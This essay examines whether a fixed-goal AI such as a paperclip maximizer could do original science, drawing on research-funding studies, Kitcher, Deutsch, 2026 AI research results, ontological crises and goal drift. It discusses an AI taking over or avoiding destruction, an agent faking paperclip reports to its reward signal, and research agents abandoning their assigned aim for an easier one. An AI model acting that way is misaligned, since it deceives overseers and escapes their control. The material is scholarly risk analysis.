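In *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939), Abraham Flexner, an educator and a founder of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, recalls asking George Eastman of Kodak who was the most useful worker in science. Eastman named Guglielmo Marconi, for the radio. Flexner replied that Marconi's share in it was practically negligible. He credited James Clerk Maxwell, who made abstruse calculations about electricity and magnetism in 1865, and Heinrich Hertz, who later detected the waves that Maxwell's theory implied. In a passage that The Marginalian (2012) reprints, Flexner says that neither man had a practical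 aim, and that Marconi added only the last technical detail, a receiving device that engineers soon discarded.

Somebody trying to invent the radio in 1865 would have had little reason to fund Maxwell's calculations in particular, so the story fits Stanley and Lehman's account well. But Flexner traced it backwards from a success, and that method misses the seemingly useless work that never led to anything. Backreaction's *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (2012) quotes his admission that free inquiry would also free some "harmless cranks" and waste some money. The National Academies' *Furthering America's Research Enterprise* (2014) counts even dead ends as useful, because they steer researchers towards more promising work. A funder needs to know how much was wasted for each success like Maxwell's, which can't be learned from single stories.

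Two American studies of the 1960s tried to be more systematic. Project Hindsight, for the Department of Defense, listed the pieces of research and development behind a set of weapon systems. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), the original version of its report said that recent undirected research had contributed "very small" amounts. After the National Science Foundation (NSF) and another federal agency expressed concern, the final version said only that recent research had contributed most when it was "oriented". The NSF then commissioned its own study, TRACES, from the Illinois Institute of Technology. TRACES found that research with no practical mission had contributed far more than Hindsight suggested.

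The studies covered different periods. Hindsight went back 20 years from the development of each weapon. TRACES had no such limit, and it found that 75 to 80% of the non-mission research behind the innovations it studied had taken place at least 15 to 20 years before those innovations were introduced. Suppose an innovation drew on 100 pieces of undirected research and 40 of directed research, and all the directed work was recent. Undirected research would make up 71% of the total, but if 80 of the undirected pieces were too old to count, its share would fall to 33%.

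A short window can therefore turn a large majority into a minority, but the third in this example is still not "very small", so other differences must have mattered too. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine notes that the studies looked at different kinds of innovation and categorised the research differently. It also defends Hindsight's 20-year window. If important work lay just beyond the limit, one might expect the number of contributions to rise towards it, but the number fell sharply. This defence is weaker for undirected research. Most of the contributions were directed, so the total could fall even if a good deal of undirected work lay further back.

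Each study's findings also suited the agency that paid for it. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, accuses the NSF of using very unscientific studies to discredit Hindsight's results. Even perfect counts would have the same gap as Flexner's story, because both studies started from innovations that had succeeded.

A better design is to select scientists when they receive funding and follow them forward, so that failures count too. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with others funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). According to MIT News, HHMI support lasts five years and is often renewed, and HHMI encourages its scientists to take risks. The NIH grants had short review cycles, required scientists to deliver results specified in advance, and were hard to renew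 after a failure. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to NIH scientists with records like those of the HHMI scientists, and compared how each group's work changed over time. The HHMI scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and moved into newer lines of research.

This is stronger evidence than Flexner's because it has a comparison group, but it may exaggerate the effect. The HHMI selects a small elite, and if its selectors can recognize promise that doesn't yet appear in a scientist's record, weighting by past record will not remove that advantage. A review on the blog Nintil suggests that the effect may be too large to be true, and reports Azoulay's doubt that the scheme would work on a larger scale. The study also concerns how funders treat failure. The HHMI wants biomedical results and gets them partly by not insisting on particular ones, which a paperclip maximizer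 could also do.

### Credit-seekers and truth-seekers

Curiosity is one motive for undirected research, but a community can also explore widely when its members have other motives, as Kitcher (1990) shows in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*. In the 1920s and 1930s, geologists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could move continents. A few, including Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift anyway. They may have been unreasonable given the evidence at the time, but Kitcher thinks geology was better off for having them.

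He imagines chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule and can use either of two methods. If *n* of them use method *i*, the chance that it succeeds is

*p<sub>i</sub>*(*n*) = *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − e<sup>−*kn*</sup>)

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the most that the method could achieve with unlimited workers, and *k* measures how quickly extra workers help. For simplicity, at most one method can succeed. Suppose there are ten chemists, *k* is 0.5, *p*<sub>1</sub> is 0.6 and *p*<sub>2</sub> is 0.3.

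| Chemists on method 1 | Chemists on method 2 | Chance that someone finds the structure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 59.6% |
| 7 | 3 | 81.5% |
| 6 | 4 | 83.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 82.6% |

If scientists who care only about finding the truth each choose the more promising of two methods, they all choose the same one. The tenth scientist to work on it adds almost nothing, and nobody tries the other method.

Now suppose the chemists care only about winning a prize, and that if a method succeeds, everyone using it is equally likely to win. With all ten on method 1, each has about a 6% chance. A chemist who switched to method 2 alone would have a chance of 0.3 × (1 − e<sup>−0.5</sup>), or about 12%, so one switches, and then a second and a third. With seven on method 1 and three on method 2, each chemist's chance is 8.3% on method 1 and 7.8% on method 2, and anyone who moved would do worse. This division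 gives the group an 81.5% chance of success, close to the best possible and far above what the truth-seekers achieve.

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that the custom of giving credit only to whoever makes a discovery first is especially good at spreading effort in this way. But Kitcher found that if a method needs many workers before it is likely to succeed, nobody may want to be the first to switch, so a large community of credit-seekers can get stuck on one method. It then helps if laboratory directors can move whole groups at once. The project page *Division of Cognitive Labor* says that slightly relaxing two assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models substantially changes how the models behave. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, adds that rewarding only the first discoverer discourages scientists from checking each other's results.

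The truth-seekers in this model do badly because each ignores what the others are doing. Kitcher says they could reach the best split if they cared about the community finding the answer and agreed that some of them should work on the less promising method. A fixed-goal AI that directed ten laboratories would be like his "philosopher-monarch", who assigns scientists to projects. It could assign six laboratories to one method and four to the other without relying on prizes or on the scientists' love of truth. So the models show that dividing effort among methods is valuable, and that doing so requires neither curiosity nor love of truth.

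### How large the portfolio should be

A fixed-goal AI that reserves part of its budget for undirected research, as an investor does for risky shares, has to decide how much to spend. Kitcher's monarch has an easy task because he knows *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and *k*. When the best plan is to divide the workers, the number to put on method 1 is

*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*<sub>1</sub> − ln *p*<sub>2</sub>) / 2*k*

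where *N* is the total number of workers. If the planner underestimates method 2, whose true *p*<sub>2</sub> is 0.3, the effect is as follows.

| Planner's estimate of *p*<sub>2</sub> | Split it chooses | Actual chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 and 4 | 83.0% |
| 0.03 | 8 and 2 | 77.9% |
| 0.003 | 10 and 0 | 59.6% |

If the planner's estimate of method 2's value is ten times too low, the chance of success falls by only about five percentage points. If it is a hundred times too low, the planner puts everybody on method 1 and loses all the benefit of dividing the work. Overestimating can also do little harm. If method 2 were worthless and the planner still put four chemists on it, the chance of success would fall only from 59.6% to 57.0%, because the six chemists on method 1 already achieve 95% of what it can do. So the planner doesn't need an accurate estimate of the value of undirected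 research, as long as it knows that more directed work would add little. If method 1 still needed many more workers, the same mistake would reduce the chance of success by more.

Undirected research is harder to plan for than method 2 because it has no single question to answer. The maximizer could estimate the average return on such research, as it could for odd patches of dirt, but only from records that include the failures. Flexner's story, Hindsight and TRACES all leave those out. The approach of Azoulay and colleagues could supply such records, though the maximizer would have to estimate how many paperclips a high-impact paper leads to.

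It would also have to wait long enough before judging the results. Suppose an undirected project uses 3 million paperclips and eventually yields 8 million on average, but only a quarter of the yield appears within 15 years, a delay in line with TRACES's figures. A planner that judges the project after 15 years would count 2 million paperclips, conclude that it was making a loss, and stop. A planner that knew about the delay could multiply the 2 million by four and continue. An agent with a very long future could wait and measure the delay itself, but one racing a rival would have to estimate it from studies of human history, which disagree.

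## Whether a discoverer must be able to revise its own aims

A planner that waits fifteen years for undirected research to produce results still has the aim it started with. The physicist David Deutsch thinks that a mind that can never question its aim will be bad at discovery, however patient it is. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create explanations. His argument has four steps.

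1. All new knowledge comes from guessing explanations and criticizing the guesses.
2. The search for explanations has no predetermined objective.
3. Objectives are themselves ideas, which a thinker creates during the search and keeps improving.
4. So a mind confined to one objective is worse at overcoming difficulties that nobody foresaw.

Deutsch takes the first step of his argument from the philosopher Karl Popper. Someone copying a neighbour's way of making fire has to guess why the neighbour cuts a groove in the wood and puts kindling in it, and most first guesses are wrong. Updating probabilities can help the learner choose among guesses but can't produce new ones. A planner has the same problem with possibilities it has never thought of. An ideal agent with Solomonoff's prior avoids this problem because it starts with every computable theory, but a real agent needs some way of producing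 guesses. A paperclip maximizer could use any method that worked, so this step doesn't count against fixed goals.

The second step contrasts science with chess. A chess program searches the possible continuations of a game for one that ends in checkmate, or at least a draw. There are too many to search completely, and Deutsch says that every improvement since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the search to the branches most likely to reach that end. This works because the program can recognize a win. Nobody can recognize a true explanation in the same way because, as Popper held, there is no criterion of truth. But a searcher can have an objective without being able to verify each step towards it. For example, the paperclip maximizer can count its paperclips even though it may never be certain that its theory of metal fatigue is true.

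Deutsch says a thinking chess player might decide mid-game to play the most interesting continuation instead of the winning one, or invent a new game. Either choice would take it outside what Müller and Cannon call a frame. It might also play better because it enjoys chess or borrows ideas from its other interests. A chess program cannot have such thoughts because its designers did not allow for them, and Deutsch holds that a thinking machine must be able to consider any idea.

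A fixed final goal rules out much less than that. Like Häggström's Go player, a maximizer could consider someone else's aim without accepting it, work out what a person with that aim would try, and use whatever helped.

Deutsch supports the last step with evidence from prehistory. Early humans had brains capable of invention, yet their technology barely changed for hundreds of thousands of years. He infers that their cultures trained children to dread any new behaviour, so that everybody grew up wanting only to collect rewards and avoid punishments. He points out that people whose creativity was confined in this way failed to solve unexpected problems and stopped making progress, rather than turning the planet into paperclips.

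Nobody can observe how those parents treated unconventional children, so the main evidence for the training is the lack of progress it is supposed to explain. Small populations might also have slowed invention. Deutsch accepts that population matters but denies that it has ever been the biggest factor, citing ancient Athens, which outdid the rest of the world of its time. Even if he is right, those cultures suppressed new methods, which is much more restrictive than having a fixed goal, since a paperclip maximizer would have no reason to fear a better way of drawing wire.

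Deutsch also says that a stream of externally imposed rewards and punishments is poison to creative thought. That is plausible for people, because the rewards compete with their own wishes, but a paperclip maximizer has no competing goal.

### Dewey and Millgram on learning what to want

In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), John Dewey argued that nobody can judge an end apart from the means of reaching it. He illustrated this with Charles Lamb's comic story about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, and the owners scorch their fingers on the meat, lick them and like the taste. From then on, they build houses and burn them down with pigs inside to get roast pork. If ends had their value independently of means, Dewey said, there would be nothing absurd in this. He thought of an aim as a plan for dealing with some trouble, which people should revise as they learn what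 they must give up for it and what else it brings about.

Dewey's villagers, who burn down houses to roast pigs, look foolish because they waste something that matters by their own standards. A fixed-goal agent has standards of that kind too. Even if it cared only about roast pork, it would stop burning houses once it learned that a small fire cooks a pig just as well and leaves wood for the next one. Dewey went further and denied that people have any ends exempt from this sort of appraisal. If he was right, no human has a final goal in the strict sense, but this doesn't show that a machine couldn't have one.

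Elijah Millgram's *Practical Induction* (1997) argues against the view that practical reasoning consists only of finding means to ends we already have. Millgram thinks we also learn from experience what is worth wanting, much as we learn from observation what is true. Desires suited to one environment may be useless in another, so an agent in new surroundings has to find out what matters there. For example, someone who moves from a farm to a city may want a large garden, then learn after neglecting one for a year that she would rather have her evenings free. The argument is promising for critics of fixed goals because research constantly takes people into unfamiliar situations.

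A defender of fixed goals would say that the woman has only learned that gardens no longer give her something she wanted all along, such as contentment. Millgram would deny that there has to be such a deeper desire. The question is hard to settle in the case of people, because their wants are many and vague. A maximizer new to the science of crystals would also have to learn what matters there, such as whether to care more about strength or self-repair, but it would learn this by finding out which leads to more paperclips.

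### Which aims have to change

All three arguments give good reasons to think that a discoverer must be able to change its intermediate aims and its standards. Suppose the maximizer sets out to make wire that survives 100 bends. It finds that this takes an alloy three times as expensive, and that people rarely bend a paperclip more than ten times, so it drops the target. It then notices that one of the rejected alloys resists rust and starts an unplanned project on rust. The maximizer has criticized and replaced its objectives, as Deutsch says a thinker should. Its final goal helped, because 100 bends was a bad target for achieving that goal.

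To reach his conclusion, Deutsch would have to show that exempting one idea from revision makes an agent worse at revising its other ideas. This can happen when the exempt idea is a belief. Lysenko, for example, rejected facts about inheritance because he thought they contradicted his principles. A desire for paperclips is different, because no fact about crystals can contradict it.

One of Deutsch's own premises also counts against him. He holds that any universal computer can carry out the computations of any other, given enough time and memory. A maximizer with enough of both could therefore simulate a physicist who chose her own problems, and search her work for results that served its goal. Deutsch would presumably answer that the physicist, not the maximizer, made the discoveries. He also says that a thinking machine with no power to choose its own path would be morally entitled to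 rebel, and that sooner or later some would. The maximizer would have to guard against rebellion by its simulated researchers, but that danger would not stop their research from serving a fixed goal.

### Machines that work towards aims set by people

If Deutsch is right, machines that work towards aims set by somebody else should do badly when they meet unforeseen difficulties. Recent AI research is an imperfect test of this. It shows how far a machine can get when people supply the aim, and which decisions people still make. It can't show directly how a fixed final goal affects a mind, because nobody knows whether today's systems have final goals.

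AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is the simplest case. A user chooses a problem and writes a program that scores any proposed solution. A language model suggests changes to existing solutions, the program scores each new version, and the better ones become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs.

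Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine among systems whose results a program can grade. The Darwin Gödel Machine modifies its own code and keeps new versions according to their scores on two programming tests. A system can evidently change much of how it works without changing the standard of success that people set for it. But neither system could investigate why steel wire breaks unless somebody first wrote a program that could grade explanations.

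### Open problems in mathematics

Proofs are easier to grade than explanations. For a test that the research organization Epoch AI published in September 2026, the mathematician Thomas Bloom selected 68 of the 652 unsolved problems on his website, which collects questions that Paul Erdős posed during the 20th century. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) call the selection a very personal judgment. Seven of the 68 problems concern Sidon sets, a favourite topic of Bloom's. A problem counted as solved if a machine proved or disproved it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

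Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that five models each had one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other models solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts, many with larger budgets. The total cost across all attempts was more than $220,000. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of those solutions came from one release of proofs by OpenAI.

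Most of these problems had occupied mathematicians for decades, so solving them meant overcoming difficulties that had stopped people. The machine did this with a completely fixed objective, down to the wording of the statement, which counts against a strong version of Deutsch's claim. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method that everybody had missed, so a solution doesn't guarantee a significant new idea.

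Someone also had to make decisions that the fixed wording doesn't show. In an earlier project, an AI agent worked on an Erdős problem about the "density" of a set. It disproved the statement under one reading of "density" and proved it under another, and a third reading remains open. When an Erdős problem was not precise enough for the new test, Bloom chose the single question that he thought best captured its spirit. A person, then, made the kind of revision that Dewey and Deutsch describe.

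OpenAI's release was much larger and is harder to assess. On 6 October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts, covering 372 groups of results, by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. OpenAI's team had assembled sets of unsolved problems for such tests, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*. But Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that some mathematicians suspect the model posed some of the questions itself. Those questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, and the mathematicians doubt that anyone at the company would have thought of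 them. OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked.

By OpenAI's count, Lean proofs cover about 42% of the main results. Even with a Lean proof, mathematicians have to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted about an earlier set of OpenAI proofs. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, and it has revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, whereas Infobae credits outside experts.

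Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, some possibly serious, in the proofs that Lean has not checked. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve as well. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

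A month earlier, OpenAI published its best-known result, a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. People clearly chose this target, for reasons that had little to do with fluid motion itself. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it set its model to work on the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems only after hearing that its rival Anthropic had solved at least one. Two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes allege that OpenAI used their data and ideas, which the company denies.

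Later reports show how hard such work is to check. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for Navier–Stokes does not match the accompanying paper. Hansen still thinks the code proves a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. On 26 October OpenAI also claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of modern physics, is mathematically sound. It has kept the 1,147-page document private while five physicists decide whether they are convinced.

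Even correct proofs may not satisfy Deutsch, who asks for explanations. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found that one of his favourite problems had been solved but could not understand the paper. A proof that nobody can follow adds little to human understanding, though it could still help a maximizer that needed to know only whether the theorem was true.

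### The enzyme dispute

Anthropic left more of the judgment to its Claude models in biology work it announced on 23 September 2026. Its scientists asked them to search a DNA database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents spent 21 hours on the search, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The pattern resembles the bacterial system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

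The scientists chose the enzyme family, and the agents had to decide what was interesting about it. Anthropic's staff then ran laboratory experiments, but they have not established what the system does or whether it can edit genes. No journal has reviewed the work.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says that he and his colleagues had already studied the system for four years. They had shared key findings with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers, and he worries that Anthropic trained later models on those findings. Anthropic replies in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts and knows of no earlier publication describing the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports no established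 evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work.

Whether Claude found the pattern independently also affects what the case shows about judgment. If it did, its idea of what was interesting matched that of specialists who had worked on the same system for four years. If it had somehow absorbed their findings, the judgment was largely theirs. Either way, the agents were carrying out an assignment, and nothing suggests that they had to revise the assignment's purpose to notice the pattern.

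### Research without an automatic scorer

Kirgis and colleagues tested an AI agent on whole research projects. They took one question from each of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a model was built to handle. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for use of the model and separate computing for experiments. The original authors, who had written the questions, graded the agent's papers as they would submissions to a leading conference and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

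The agents managed all the engineering, and the authors thought their opening hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial data sets and gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents' own review step never accepted a draft and identified many of the faults the authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

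This result supports one of Deutsch's claims, that guessing and criticism have to work together. These agents could do both, but their criticism rarely led to a better guess.

The agent that was supposed to build a detector replaced its aim with an easier and less interesting one, so the agents' trouble was not that they held too firmly to an aim. After its early attempts failed, it argued that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper about that instead. It ran out of approaches around 110 hours before the original deadline and finished with 59% of its model budget unspent. An agent that cared more steadily about answering the question would have had good reason to start again. Kirgis and colleagues note that they required a paper and gave the agents no option to abstain, which may have encouraged the change of aim.

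Two questions are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. When the team repeated the detector project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in much the same way, although it found a more realistic data set.

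| Work | Who chose the problem | Who set the standard | Who checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | The user | The user, in a scoring program | The scoring program |
| Erdős test | Thomas Bloom | Epoch AI, which required a proof or disproof | Lean |
| OpenAI's manuscripts | OpenAI, perhaps with some questions from the model | OpenAI decided what was significant | Lean for about 42% of main results, with other checks incomplete |
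| Enzyme search | Anthropic's scientists, who left the choice of candidates to the agents | Partly the agents, who judged what was interesting | Anthropic's scientists, without peer review |
| Two research projects | The original papers' authors | Kirgis and colleagues, using a conference's criteria | The original papers' authors |

AI systems have succeeded most clearly where the standard of success is most exact. Deutsch could say he would expect this of systems that only pursue set objectives. But we would expect the same pattern if today's models have had less useful feedback on research judgment than on proofs and programs. Separating the two explanations would require comparing equally capable systems, some free to revise their final goals and some not, and nobody has done this.

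A defender of Deutsch can fairly point out that people did most of the choosing and much of the interpreting. A machine would have to do both to make discoveries without them. That would require judgment, but not necessarily the ability to revise its own aims. The people who did this work were often pursuing other goals, as OpenAI was when it set out to match a rival.

### Deutsch's own test

The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* describes a test of general intelligence proposed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Suppose a future model, GPT-8, solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling Einstein's theory of gravity with quantum mechanics, and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him the model had general intelligence. He thinks human thinking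 is "primarily about choosing motivations", so we recognize a general intelligence by the story of how it came to care about a problem.

Quantum gravity is a harder test than an Erdős problem because nobody has written down, in Lean or anywhere else, exactly what a solution must say, so the machine would have to help decide what counts as an answer. OpenAI's mathematical results do not meet the other half of the test, which concerns the machine's reasons for choosing the problem. The company chose to attack the Millennium problems, and it has not said whether the model posed any of the questions in the October release.

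A paperclip maximizer could pass the test, at least as Altman worded it. It might truthfully explain that it expected a theory of quantum gravity to reveal new ways of making things, that it had compared this project with a thousand others, and that it had abandoned several early approaches and one early idea of what the theory should explain. Deutsch could object that the maximizer had chosen its problems and methods but never its motivation. But his argument implies that a mind with a single final goal should be bad at solving problems full of unforeseen difficulties, and the maximizer would already have solved one.

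## Whether open-ended exploration would change the AI's goals

So far the argument from science has been that an AI with a fixed goal could not do original research. A defender could argue instead that the AI could do the research but would not keep the goal. The paperclip maximizer's makers described paperclips in terms of wire and atoms, and if it solved quantum gravity, its new theory might contain nothing that exactly fits those words. On this view, the AI would want something other than paperclips by the time its discoveries made it dangerous. Whether that would be better depends on what it wanted instead.

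### Discoveries that undo the terms of a goal

An agent's goal may refer to things in its model of the world, which computer scientists call its ontology. If the agent replaces the model, the goal may no longer refer to anything. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The goal is easy to state in classical physics, because temperature depends on how atoms move. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its model may not include them. The agent then needs another way to tell good outcomes from bad ones before it can plan.

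A more exact goal has the same problem. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page on a website about AI safety, gives the example of a program that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond is defined as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the AI learns that atoms are not basic, and its best theory describes only fields spread through space, that theory has no term for the number of carbon atoms.

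An AI is usually expected to keep its goal because it would judge any proposed change by that goal. Häggström's maximizer, for example, judges a change by how many paperclips would result. This reason doesn't apply when the diamond maximizer chooses between two readings of "diamond", because it has to choose a reading before it can measure how much diamond there would be.

De Blanc proposed translating the goal. Let φ(*r* | *s*) be the probability that state *s* in the new model corresponds to state *r* in the old one. The agent then values each new state at the average value of the old states it corresponds to:

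*U*<sub>new</sub>(*s*) = Σ<sub>*r*</sub> φ(*r* | *s*) *U*<sub>old</sub>(*r*)

A program finds φ by trial and error:

1. It starts with a random translation from the new model to the old one and another in the opposite direction.
2. It translates a new state into the old model, predicts there what an action would do, and translates the prediction back.
3. It measures how far the result lies from the new model's own prediction. It does the same starting from the old model, and also compares what each model expects the agent to see.
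4. It adjusts both translations to make the total mismatch as small as possible.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle square about evenly between the old second and third. The agent's goal is therefore still to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

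If the agent's goal had been the third of the four squares, the same translation would have given a value of 1 to the fourth of the five squares and about 0.5 to the middle one. The agent would then go to the fourth square, which is right if the designer wanted it next to the right-hand end but wrong if the designer wanted it two steps from the left-hand end. The method compares only the structure of the two models, which doesn't show which of these the designer meant.

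De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. A roughly correct translation could also lead a powerful agent to do something strange. Suppose the diamond maximizer's translation assigns a 1% chance that some exotic form of matter corresponds to diamond, and the AI can make a thousand times as much of it with the same energy. Making the exotic matter would then score ten times as high as making real diamond, so the AI would make no diamonds.

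The danger is small for familiar objects. De Blanc expects the two models to resemble each other because both describe the same reality. A new theory also usually agrees with the old one wherever the old one worked. Jewellers still wanted diamonds after physicists adopted quantum mechanics, and could still recognize them. A paperclip maximizer would likewise recognize ordinary paperclips. Its new theory would leave the goal unclear only for things that nobody had imagined when they set it.

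A designer can avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, which stay the same when its theories change. Hutter's version of AIXI maximizes a reward signal, so it never faces the problem. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal that stands in for it. For example, a paperclip maximizer built this way might send itself false reports of paperclips instead of making them.

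### Whether a radical inquirer has to drift

Gillis (2016), in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, draws the opposite lesson from human resilience. He thinks people survive upheavals in their picture of the world because they don't have one uniform goal. The same person weighs things differently when making coffee in the morning than when out walking in the evening. People also absorb parts of other people's outlooks by imagining how they see things. When a great discovery arrives, many slightly different versions of a person work on it, with varying success, and the results merge. This makes people good at coping with new theories, but it also lets their values shift.

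Gillis argues that if this is the only way to get through an ontological crisis, any mind capable of pioneering science must be open to changes in what it values. A paperclip maximizer with a rigid goal could not do the radical research needed to take over, and people could notice it and destroy it. One that could do the research would have drifted to another goal first.

Gillis doesn't prove that this is the only way, and de Blanc's translation is an alternative, although it has worked only on a toy problem. Holding many perspectives also doesn't require holding many goals. The maximizer could keep twenty rival translations of "paperclip", check them against familiar cases, and drop the ones that misclassified ordinary paperclips, without having to ask whether paperclips were worth making.

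A weaker version of his claim, that each scientific revolution could shift the goal a little, is harder to dismiss, because familiar cases won't settle how to translate the goal for unfamiliar ones. If each of ten revolutions independently changed the agent's verdict on 5% of possible objects, the verdict would change at least once for about 40% of them. The agent might go from judging whether bent paperclips count to judging whether exotic matter does, but nothing in this process would make it care about people.

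Gillis expects, but doesn't promise, that open-ended exploration would change a maximizer's goal before the AI consumes everything, though the new goal may be weirdly alien. He speculates that AIs whose goals drift this way might tend to keep as many options open as possible, and he sees only a small hope that they would value exchanging ideas with humans.

### Exploration that becomes an end

Human curiosity shows that a means can become an end. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes three things that can differ when a search produces agents. The ideal objective is what the person running the search wants, the explicit incentives are what the search rewards, and the agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue. Evolution rewarded only survival and reproduction, but it produced people who want food and sex and use birth control.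 People also pursue questions that will never help them survive.

The same could happen to an AI in training. If exploring often leads to success, training may strengthen the tendency to explore until the AI pursues novelty even when novelty doesn't help it succeed. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* describes a hypothetical AI that wants its code to use memory elegantly, because that preference once served another goal and training made it permanent. Yudkowsky and Soares concede there that language models might mix useful strategies into their final goals, as humans did.

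Whether an AI would replace its curiosity with a value-of-information calculation, as they suggest, depends on whether it values exploring for its own sake. If it explores only as a means to another goal, it has good reason to adopt a more efficient method. If it already values exploring itself, Häggström's argument applies to curiosity as much as to making paperclips, because the AI would judge the replacement partly by how much exploring it would lose. Similarly, scientists still pursue questions with no practical use even after learning that curiosity evolved because it helped their ancestors survive.

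Exploration doesn't give an agent a new final goal unless something modifies the agent in response to what happens. Evolution modified our ancestors this way over many generations, and training does the same to AI systems. A maximizer that had finished training and changed only its beliefs would keep its final goal even if it studied crystals for a thousand years, but that goal could change if a company kept training it on the results of its experiments.

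This process could give an AI curiosity, but no other human value. Human curiosity comes with other responses, such as the kinship people feel when they watch a raccoon investigate a sealed container. According to the supplement, this feeling needs additional machinery in the brain. An AI could acquire a love of experiments without that machinery, and might regard people mainly as interesting things to experiment on.

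### Exploration that destroys the explorer

An agent that explores without limit may not survive long enough for its goal to matter. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a version of this for agents that learn from rewards between 0 and 1. Their theorem concerns agents with a demanding guarantee called asymptotic optimality. Whatever computable world such an agent is in, its expected reward must eventually come as close as you like to the best it could get from its current position. (If the agent has fallen into a trap, the best it could get is whatever is possible inside the trap.)

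They also assume that the real world contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action that leads to nearly perfect rewards forever. Under these conditions, with probability 1, any event that could happen to the agent either happens or eventually becomes permanently unreachable. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or becomes unable to destroy itself even if it tries. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They compare it to mental hospitals, where the staff know that even a pen can give a patient the means of self-destruction.

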